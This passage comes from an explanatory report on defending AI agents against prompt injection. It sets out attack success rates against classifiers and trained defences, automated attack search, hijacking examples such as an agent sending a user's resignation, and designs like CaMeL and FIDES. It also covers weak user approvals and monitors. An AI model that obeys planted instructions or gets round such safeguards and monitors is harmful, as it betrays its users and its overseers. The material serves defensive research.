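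Training can also teach a model instruction ranking, a general rule about which source to obey, rather than resistance to particular attacks. OpenAI trains its gpt-oss models this way. In tests by He and colleagues, fixed attacks still hijacked gpt-oss-20b in 47% of test cases on average, and an attack program that kept revising its text hijacked it in 37 of 40 hard cases. The researchers didn't test a version of the model without instruction ranking, so these results don't show how much the ranking helped or whether it made the model complete fewer tasks.

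### Marking and scanning what the agent reads

Content marking changes the prompt, not the model. In spotlighting, the harness adds special marks throughout outside content and tells the model not to trust instructions found between them. In sandwiching, it repeats the user's request after the outside content. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a similar method in Gemini, which adds reminders to stick to the user's task and ignore instructions in the content.

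The position of a reminder seems to matter a great deal. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that explaining prompt injection before the outside content barely helped in tests on Gemini 2.0. A warning placed after the content worked much better against fixed attacks. But the warning told the model not to reveal the user's private information, so it could also stop an assistant from sending a passport number to a travel agent even when the user had asked it to.

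Marking is easy to add and usually has little effect on how many ordinary tasks a model completes. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about as many with spotlighting or sandwiching as without them. Llama-3.3 70B was an exception, as its completion rate fell from 57% to 39% with spotlighting.

An input classifier is a separate, often small, model that checks outside content for planted instructions before the agent reads it. In Google's version, if every email or file that Gemini needs for an answer looks malicious, the user gets no answer. If only some do, Gemini answers from the rest. The user sees a notice with a link to an explanation.

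A classifier with a low error rate can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because planted instructions are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 1,240 false alarms for each page that contained a planted instruction. Google's researchers tested a simple filter that looks for improbable strings of words. They set it to a 1% false alarm rate, which they called high, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

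A false alarm from an agent's filter can remove the document the user needed. Adding a classifier called PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. With two smaller models, He and colleagues found little or no such loss from PIGuard, so its effect seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

Even when a classifier correctly flags a planted instruction and prevents a hijacking, the attacker can still stop the agent from completing the user's task, because many classifiers discard the whole document, including the harmless part. Under one type of attack, Qwen3-4B completed 32% of its users' tasks with no protection and 16% with a classifier called PromptGuard, which stopped nearly every hijacking.

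### What happens when the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller organisations. Ten of the 12 defences they tested were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules.

Most of the prompt injection tests used an automated search. A model wrote a planted instruction, tried it on the protected agent, received a score and comments on the result, and wrote a better version. It had up to 800 attempts per scenario. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. The adaptive rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

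| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate, fixed attack | Attack success rate, adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google's classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI's classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
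| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, the outside content must have prompted them.

The trained models did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search succeeded against it in 96% of scenarios. An attack program trained by trial and error beat another trained defence, StruQ, in every case. The same program also beat Data Sentinel, a detector whose developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

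People did even better than the search. More than 500 took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

In these worst-case tests, the attacker could watch the agent respond, received the classifier's confidence score and needed only one success in 800 attempts. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant sees neither the responses nor the score, but anyone can open an account with the same product and practise there first. Attackers typically needed only 46 attempts to get past even PIGuard, the strongest classifier in the table.

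The model mattered as much as the defence. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with spotlighting. The same defence can therefore add real protection to one model and almost none to another.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against a much weaker attacker, who learned only whether each planted instruction had worked and had six rounds to improve it. With GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 28% of cases, compared with 52% with no defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard in only 4.6% of cases.

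Their results also show how a defence can seem effective because the model itself resists the attacks. Even with no defence, fixed attacks hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases, so any product tested on that model with those attacks would appear to work.

Ma and colleagues found that vague requests were the most dangerous. When a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the agent has to take its tasks from outside content, and a planted instruction can look like one more item on the list. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54% of cases where the user had left the choice of action open and in 17% of cases where the user had specified everything. Precise requests are safer, but people use agents partly to avoid spelling everything out. Defences that limited the agent's actions did not show this weakness.

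### Defences that made agents more vulnerable

*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six simple defences, including spotlighting, sandwiching and a keyword filter, on simulated banking tasks. All six slightly raised the share of cases in which an attacker hijacked Qwen-2.5-14B or Qwen-3-14B. Spotlighting produced the largest rise, from 82% to 89% of 576 cases on Qwen-3-14B. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the added text distracts the model.

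The evidence that these defences do harm is limited. Qwen-2.5-14B started with an attack success rate of 97%, which left little room to get worse, and the defences made almost no difference on a third model, Mistral-7B. He and colleagues found that sandwiching cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B from 33% to 17%. But the results are a good reason to test a defence on the model it will protect, because adding one isn't always harmless.

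Zhu and colleagues had more success with a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states just after it had read a tool result. On Qwen3-8B, the classifier identified 97% of hijacked runs and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones. However, they trained and tested it on the same four types of attack, and did not try to evade it. An agent that read 100 harmless results could trigger about five false alarms.

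### Google's cycle of attack and repair

A company can keep updating its defences if static ones soon fail. In April 2026, Google described how it does this for Gemini in Workspace, the office suite that includes Gmail and Docs (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

The cycle starts with finding new attacks. Google's testers simulate attacks on realistic user accounts, and automated tools generate and revise many more. Outside researchers report others for rewards, sometimes at live events where they can try features before release. Google also collects attacks that others have published.

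Security staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know about it, record its technique and effect in a central catalogue, and assign someone to deal with it. A system called Simula then generates synthetic variants, which Google splits into training and test sets.

Google uses the new examples to retrain its classifiers, rewrite the instructions it gives to models that act as safeguards, and train Gemini itself. Retraining takes time, so engineers can first change the settings of simpler protections when a threat is urgent, for instance to block a particular text pattern.

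Finally, Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with the new defence on and then off. This is a sound way to measure what the defence adds, because it tests the whole product and not just the model. Gavish says that training has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but gives no rates from before or after. The only percentage in the post is a 75% boost to synthetic data generation, which measures how much test material Google can produce, not how well users are protected.

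The tests are also limited because the training and test examples are both variants of attacks already in the catalogue. A good score shows that Gemini resists variants of known attacks. It is weaker evidence that Gemini would resist a new kind of attack, which Google has to discover before the cycle can help. The cycle should still work well against criminals who copy published methods.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

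OpenAI used a similar approach for its Atlas browser but relied more on an AI model to find the attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company trained this model by rewarding it for successful hijackings. Before choosing an attack, the model could try it on a simulated copy of the Atlas agent, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times. OpenAI hides that reasoning from outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

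The automated attacker found methods that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. Some led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on these attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all Atlas users in December 2025. The updated agent spotted the attack from the demonstration and warned the user. But a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

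In the same announcement, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to online scams. It said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. That is a reasonable aim, but outsiders can't judge OpenAI's progress without figures. A month after the update, OpenAI already had a report from Zenity of another way to hijack Atlas.

### When more attack examples don't help

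Google and OpenAI both assume that finding more attacks will improve defences. In November 2026, He and colleagues showed that the improvement depends on which attacks the developer finds.

Researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model in 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks, using rewards, and tested both copies with three types of attack they had not trained on. In the worst result for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, 47.5% of attacks succeeded, against 27.5% for the other copy.

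The researchers repeated the comparison with another model and another training method, and the larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons. But they used only 40 test tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. The 47.5% and 27.5% represent 19 and 11 tasks. In the other three comparisons, the results for the two collections differed by only one or two tasks, so most of the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

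He and colleagues think PISmith kept finding the same few tricks. Both tools receive a reward for variety, but they measure it by wording or by how unpredictable the text is, so they can earn it by rephrasing an old attack. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a vendor's claim to have tested an agent on thousands of successful attacks doesn't show how many were really different.

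Their remedy, PIPETTE, rewards an attack tool for finding new strategies. One model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and the software condenses these descriptions into 32 recurring strategies. Each new attack then earns an extra reward of

A × (1 − E)

where A is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and E runs from 0 to 1 according to how fully the known strategies explain it. A reworded copy of an old attack earns almost nothing.

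PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns to resist. Before each action, the agent checks whether the last tool result contains an instruction and whether the action it is planning serves the user's request. During training, it also receives feedback on each token it produces:

log(p₁ ÷ p₂)

Here p₁ is the token's probability if the developer has told the model to ignore the planted instruction, and p₂ is its probability if the developer has told the model to obey it. A positive value means the token fits the user's task better than the attacker's. Because each token has its own value, training can correct the point where the agent went wrong instead of giving one score to the whole run.

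PIPETTE's attack tool produced 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than PISmith did. A copy of the model trained on them with ordinary rewards had a worst-case attack success rate of 20%. This supports the idea that PISmith's problem was repetition among its attacks rather than their number, though the researchers say they have not shown that repetition was the only cause.

With PIPETTE's own training method added, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before any training. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. The researchers then tested three other models on the 40 hard tasks, using two attack programs that could make about 250 attempts at each task. The more effective program hijacked Llama-3.1-8B in one task, Qwen3.6-27B in two and gpt-oss-20b in four (10%).

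Those rates would probably be higher against a stronger attacker. The attack programs used a small, 4-billion-parameter model and had no information about how PIPETTE worked. They hijacked an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Meta SecAlign in at most 12.5% of the hard tasks. Nasr and colleagues' search, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter version in 96% of scenarios. The models and tasks differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of PIPETTE's low failure rate could be due to the weak attacker.

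## Can an agent be designed so that a hijacking does little harm?

An agent can be designed so that a hijacking does little harm, if the developer accepts limits on what the agent can do. Some designs stop a planted instruction from adding any action to a task, however the attacker words it. Neither training nor filters can guarantee this. But agents built this way complete fewer tasks, and false information can still corrupt the actions they do take. Most shipped versions of these designs are optional or experimental.

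These designs all assume that some attacks will fool the model. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker. The developer therefore has to consider everything the agent can do, not just what it normally does.

### Taking away one of three conditions

The simplest test of a design is whether the agent combines all three parts of Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to outside content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents data theft. Willison (2026) thinks the third is by far the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

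Developers can easily miss a route for leaking data, though. Willison warned that almost any web request can carry data out, including one made when an image loads or the user clicks a link. In EchoLeak, Copilot could leak data through an image, without sending an email.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for developers. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

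- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not act alone. A person, or some other reliable check, has to supervise it.

Meta's rule covers more than data theft, because "change things" includes deleting files and making payments. It therefore covers the attack that emptied Grok's wallet, which Willison's three conditions don't describe because the attacker took tokens rather than secrets.

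Meta applied the rule to an email assistant that has all three properties because it reads new messages, searches the inbox and sends replies. The developer can fix this in three ways.

| What the developer restricts | How the assistant then works | What the user loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside content | It processes mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from anyone new | An attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
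| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Nearly everything | It sends unwanted messages |
| Sending | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after the user approves a draft | Unattended replies to other people | It gives a distorted summary, or the user approves a bad draft |

Restricting what the assistant can send is the best choice here. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

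The rule also depends on the developer knowing what the agent can reach. A developer could reasonably have counted only two properties in Cline's issue-sorting agent, because it had few permissions. But an attacker could reach Cline's publishing keys through temporary files, which gave the agent the third property.

An agent can switch properties during a session. It might browse the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta admits that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background tasks with nobody there to approve actions.

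Users can also undo a developer's careful design. Someone who connects several tools through the Model Context Protocol may combine all three conditions, and Willison points out that the makers of the individual tools can't prevent this.

### Planning before reading

Meta's rule treats the agent as one unit. Another approach divides it between two models, one that chooses the actions without reading outside content and one that reads that content but can't act. Willison (2023) proposed this arrangement in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed it into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

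Suppose a user asks CaMeL to send a file to the address in the meeting notes.

1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the notes, extract an address, fetch the file, send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes and stores their text under a name, such as "notes". The planning model can refer to the name but never receives the text.
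3. The interpreter gives the notes to a second, quarantined model and asks for the address. This model has no tools, so all it can do is return an answer.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, and who may read the file.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the action against a policy, for example that a file may go only to people who already have access to it. If the action breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user, as TechSpot explains in its account of CaMeL.

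Now suppose an attacker has edited the notes to include an instruction to forward the user's mailbox. The instruction may completely control the quarantined model's output, but the program has no step that opens the mailbox, so it can't forward the mail however the attacker words the instruction. This design is the closest counterpart to the parameterised query that anyone has built for agents.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control flow integrity. It means the planning model alone determines which actions the agent can take, in what order and under what conditions.

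The guarantee does not cover the values used in those actions. If the attacker replaces the address in the notes, the program runs as planned and tries to send the file to the attacker. Only the policy can prevent that. It will block the transfer if the attacker has no right to read the file, but not if the developer wrote a policy that allows any recipient. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the same division, with separate models protecting the sequence of actions and labels on the data, called capabilities, protecting the values.

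CaMeL's guarantee also covers only a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect a system of connected agents, because a planted instruction that one agent reads can influence another's actions. A similar gap between two agents allowed the theft from Grok's wallet, although neither agent is known to have used CaMeL.

Agents with this protection complete fewer tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs such as CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

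They also argue that the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents is unfair. A protected agent fails a task if its policy would have required it to ask for approval even once, while an unprotected agent is treated as if someone had approved every action. But many real products ask before any important action, and a protected agent needs to ask only when it can't show that an action is safe. On AgentDojo, a basic system of labels and policies cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

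### Labels that travel with the data

Microsoft's FIDES also hides outside content from the planning model, but it plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. It relies on two labels attached to every piece of data, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were. Its permitted readers are the people who could read both:

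readers(result) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

In an example from Microsoft, Alex's agent is answering his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has written too. Priya's message is labelled as readable only by Alex and Priya, and Marco's only by Alex and Marco. An answer based on both messages can therefore be read only by Alex, so the agent can't on its own send it to Marco. The labels prevent an honest mistake here, and they would stop a theft in the same way.

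FIDES uses the labels to enforce two basic policies before each action:

- The agent may take an important action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision.
- It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

A developer can require an action to satisfy both policies, or accept either one. The reader policy alone doesn't prevent hijacking, but it limits what a hijacked agent can leak.

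The planning model can still work with content it isn't allowed to see. If the user asks it to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, it has a quarantined model write the summary, then sends it without reading it. An attacker may distort the summary but can't choose who receives it.

The planning model can also ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of possible answers. A yes or no carries one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction, and a policy may allow the agent to act on it. A manipulated answer can still do harm, for example if the question is whether to approve a loan.

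With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policies switched off, every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, let some attacks through, so separating the models isn't enough. With policies enforced, FIDES completed more tasks than a simpler agent did, 8% more using GPT-4o and 16% more using o1.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an agent protected by FIDES can still leak private information. FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or combines, but not what an observer could work out from the agent's choice of actions. Preventing such leaks would mean barring the agent from any publicly visible action after it had read something private.

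### Rules for each action

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and adds a gatekeeper between the agent and its tools. The gatekeeper applies a policy, which is a list of rules that each name a tool and the values it may receive. It blocks any action that no rule allows.

A language model writes the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Before a change takes effect, an SMT solver (a program that checks logical formulas) works out whether the change would allow any new actions. Changes that would do so need approval, while those that only tighten the policy are applied automatically.

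In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email, which contains a request to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. Someone has to approve the new permissions this requires. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows so that the agent can post only to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox. Even if this instruction causes the model that updates the policy to try to add a permission, the solver detects the attempt, and whoever approves changes can refuse it.

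On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On another test, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

Much depends on who gives that approval. Alice's request and the planted instruction both reach the agent as text in an email. If Progent refuses every new permission, the agent can't do what Alice asked. One available setting grants every new permission, which means the attacker can get permission too.

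*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent checks only tool use, so an attacker can still change what the agent tells its user.

### Agents that operate a screen

A policy can easily describe sending an email to a named person, but a computer-use agent mostly clicks on points on the screen, and a click on the same point could sign in, delete a file or open a scam site. These agents also choose each step by looking at the screen, which is outside content.

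Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL by having the planning model prepare in advance for many possible screens. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, another check tests whether the description matches what the plan expects, and the interpreter follows the corresponding branch. A plan averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

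The paper reports that agents with the protection kept "up to 57%" of the performance of leading models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 109 automatically scored tasks without the protection. With it, the agent completed 62 of them, or 57%, in at least one of five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, on the first attempt. The result shows that the approach is possible for computer use, but a user would find the agent much less reliable.

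An attacker can also mislead the quarantined model about what is on the screen. Most plans for browsing include a step that closes a cookie notice, and Foerster and colleagues showed that an advert made to look like one could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screen with the page's code and having a second model check the first, but attacks got past both. The attacker can still only choose among the branches in the plan, which is much safer than letting the attacker add new actions, but a plan to transfer money already contains a dangerous action.

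### Chrome's limits on its browsing agent

Google has put a looser version of these ideas into Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the main planning model does read web pages, so an attacker can fool it. Chrome then applies several checks:

- A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the page's content.
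- For each task, a gating function chooses which sites the agent may read and which it may also click or type on. It receives no web content.
- The agent can open web addresses that it has composed itself only if they are already known and public, because a made-up address could have private data in it.
- The agent asks before opening banking and medical sites, signing in with a saved password or making a purchase.

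Restricting which sites an agent can read and write to addresses the main danger of agentic browsers, that a page on one site can lead the agent to act on another. It helps less when the attack and the damage are on the same site. To answer email, an agent must be able to both read and write on the webmail site, so an attacker's message can get it to leak the user's mail without visiting another site.

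The critic is harder to attack than the planning model because it never reads the page. But it is still a model making a judgement, and a description of an action may not show what is wrong with it. For example, a payment to a shop looks the same whether the price came from the shop or from a planted comment.

The first version of Chrome's system was also simpler than the full design, with no separate list of sites the agent could only read. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington project, demonstrated data theft between sites in ChatGPT Atlas and found that the conditions for the same theft also existed in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, if an injection succeeded. This is weaker evidence than a working attack on Chrome, but it suggests that the separation between sites was incomplete in the version tested.

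### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL can look up an address because its planning model can plan that step in advance. It can't carry out a to-do list that the planning model hasn't read, because the actions depend on what is on the list. But people want agents partly for requests like this, and filters also protect these requests least well against attacks.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept this limit. They deliberately design agents that cannot solve "arbitrary tasks". This approach suits a company building an agent to sort invoices, but it rules out the general assistant that OpenAI and its rivals are selling.

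FIDES offers a way around the limit. The planning model can choose to read hidden content, but from then on it needs approval for important actions. If an email contains ten tasks, the user may have to approve ten actions.

Kolluri and colleagues reduced this burden with PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES that takes the policies into account as it plans. It can ask the user to vouch for the email once, then do all ten tasks. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. But a user who vouches for a long email also vouches for any planted instruction they missed.

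### False facts in a permitted action

An attacker may not need the agent to do anything unexpected. Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent to settle disputes, and a buyer's evidence includes a false refund policy. The agent was going to pay a refund anyway, but the false policy leads it to pay too much.

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) call this task tampering. They built 90 cases in office work, software projects and marketplace disputes. In each, the user's request made clear which source the agent should base its decision on, and the attacker controlled a different source that the agent also had to read. In one case, the platform's records allowed a refund of $899.99, but the buyer claimed $1,074.99.

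The researchers wrote up to six kinds of attack for each case, all aimed at the same harmful result. Some were direct requests for that result. Others gave the agent a false rule, a false account of its options or false information about the situation. Without a defence, direct requests succeeded in 15.0% of runs, false rules in 21.2% and false information about the situation in 18.6%.

These are averages over five models, with all the attacks combined:

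| Defence | Attack success rate, share of runs | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Sandwiching (repeating the user's request) | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's isolator (removing suspicious text) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| ARGUS (checking the evidence for each action) | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent barely helped, although it had stopped nearly every attack on AgentDojo. Most AgentDojo attacks need actions that the user's task doesn't require, and Progent blocks those actions. But a refund agent has to be able to pay refunds, and it learns the amount during the task. In a closer look at two models, Progent blocked only eight of the 116 harmful actions the agents attempted.

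CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, but it completed only about one task in seven, and an agent that seldom finishes a task has few chances to do harm. Zhang and colleagues wrote the CaMeL policies themselves and required values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. Looser policies might have let it finish more tasks, but might also have let more attacks through. The result shows that CaMeL suits these tasks poorly, though it may do better in other offices.

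DRIFT's isolator, a filter, gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. It cut the success rate of attacks that made direct requests to 2.4%, but attacks that gave false information about the situation still succeeded in 12.1% of runs. The researchers also reworded some attacks to avoid detection, but they used a different detector for this, so an attacker who practised against DRIFT itself would probably succeed more often.

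OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception that scammers use on people.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a safeguard should accept each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. The refund amount would then have to come from the platform's records, whatever the buyer wrote, although the buyer could still provide their own delivery address. This is stricter than checking whether a source is trusted in general, and someone would have to specify the right source for every important decision.

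### Who writes the policies?

Every guarantee in these designs depends on correct labels and policies, which take work to produce. For each tool connected through Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to define the structure of the tool's results, write a function that passes the labels on, and write or choose a policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* calls writing such policies by hand "error-prone", even with the checking tools that Progent provides.

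Labelling mistakes can also go unnoticed. In Microsoft's published version of FIDES, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, according to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026). If a developer forgot to label an email tool, FIDES would let through instructions planted in an email as if the developer had written them. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but the agent would stop or ask for approval more often until someone had labelled every tool.

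Even careful labels simplify, so they are sometimes wrong. GitHub's tool server labels everything in a private repository as trusted. That is usually right, but not when an employee has pasted in a stranger's text.

### What has shipped

| Product | What it includes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's auto browse | The User Alignment Critic and limits on sites | Part of the product by August 2026 |
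| ChatGPT | Lockdown Mode, which closes routes for sending data out | Optional; some organisations since February 2026, personal accounts since June |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | FIDES | Experimental and optional since May 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Labels, and policies for some GitHub tools | Experimental and off unless the user enables it |
| GitHub's tool server | Labels on results | Optional |

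No major maker appears to have announced a product that runs Progent or the full CaMeL design. Google comes closest with Chrome's critic, which *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes as "partially inspired" by CaMeL. But Chrome's planning model reads outside content, which CaMeL's never does, so the critic doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee.

Microsoft has released working code that other companies can build on, which matters more than another research prototype. In Copilot CLI, the code so far supports only some of GitHub's tools and none from other makers.

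Lockdown Mode is probably available to more people than any other such design, though OpenAI has not said how many use it. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages and restricts or turns off images in answers, file downloads, live connections to other apps and Agent Mode. Fixed rules enforce these limits, so an attacker can't remove them by manipulating the model. A planted instruction can still distort an answer, and OpenAI says data could leak through apps that remain enabled or through undiscovered methods (The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*).

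Willison approved of Lockdown Mode but noted that it implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode. Turning it on disables most of the features that make ChatGPT an agent.

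## Do user approvals and automatic monitors catch the rest?

User approvals stop few dangerous actions, because most people approve almost everything an agent asks to do. Automatic monitors stop many more, but they often miss actions that look ordinary and are wrong only because the user never wanted them. If a hijacked agent gets past both, the user will probably not notice, and few developers keep records that would reveal the hijacking later.

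### The last checks before an action

A confirmation prompt pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses one action. A site permission covers everything the agent does on one website, so the user decides only once. In a supervised mode, the user watches the agent and can take over. With an automatic monitor, a second model, rather than the user, judges each action before it runs. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that makers decide explicitly which check applies to each kind of risky action, such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages.

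Supervised modes demand the most attention. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a browser, and most wanted to leave the slow agent running and do something else. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study with 48 participants, compared four ways of supervising an agent. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting the problems they could see.

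### How people use confirmation prompts

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes.

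Many people avoid the approval prompts. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40% (Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*). Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may be intervening when something looks wrong instead of approving each step, which works only if they can recognise the problem.

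Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore lowered the rate but doesn't fully explain the result, because most testers failed to refuse the command even early on. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to support making an automatic alternative to user approval the default.

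Independent surveys support this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did the same. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after allowing for how much they used agents. Warnings about the risks may therefore do little on their own to make people review actions more closely.

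### What the prompt shows

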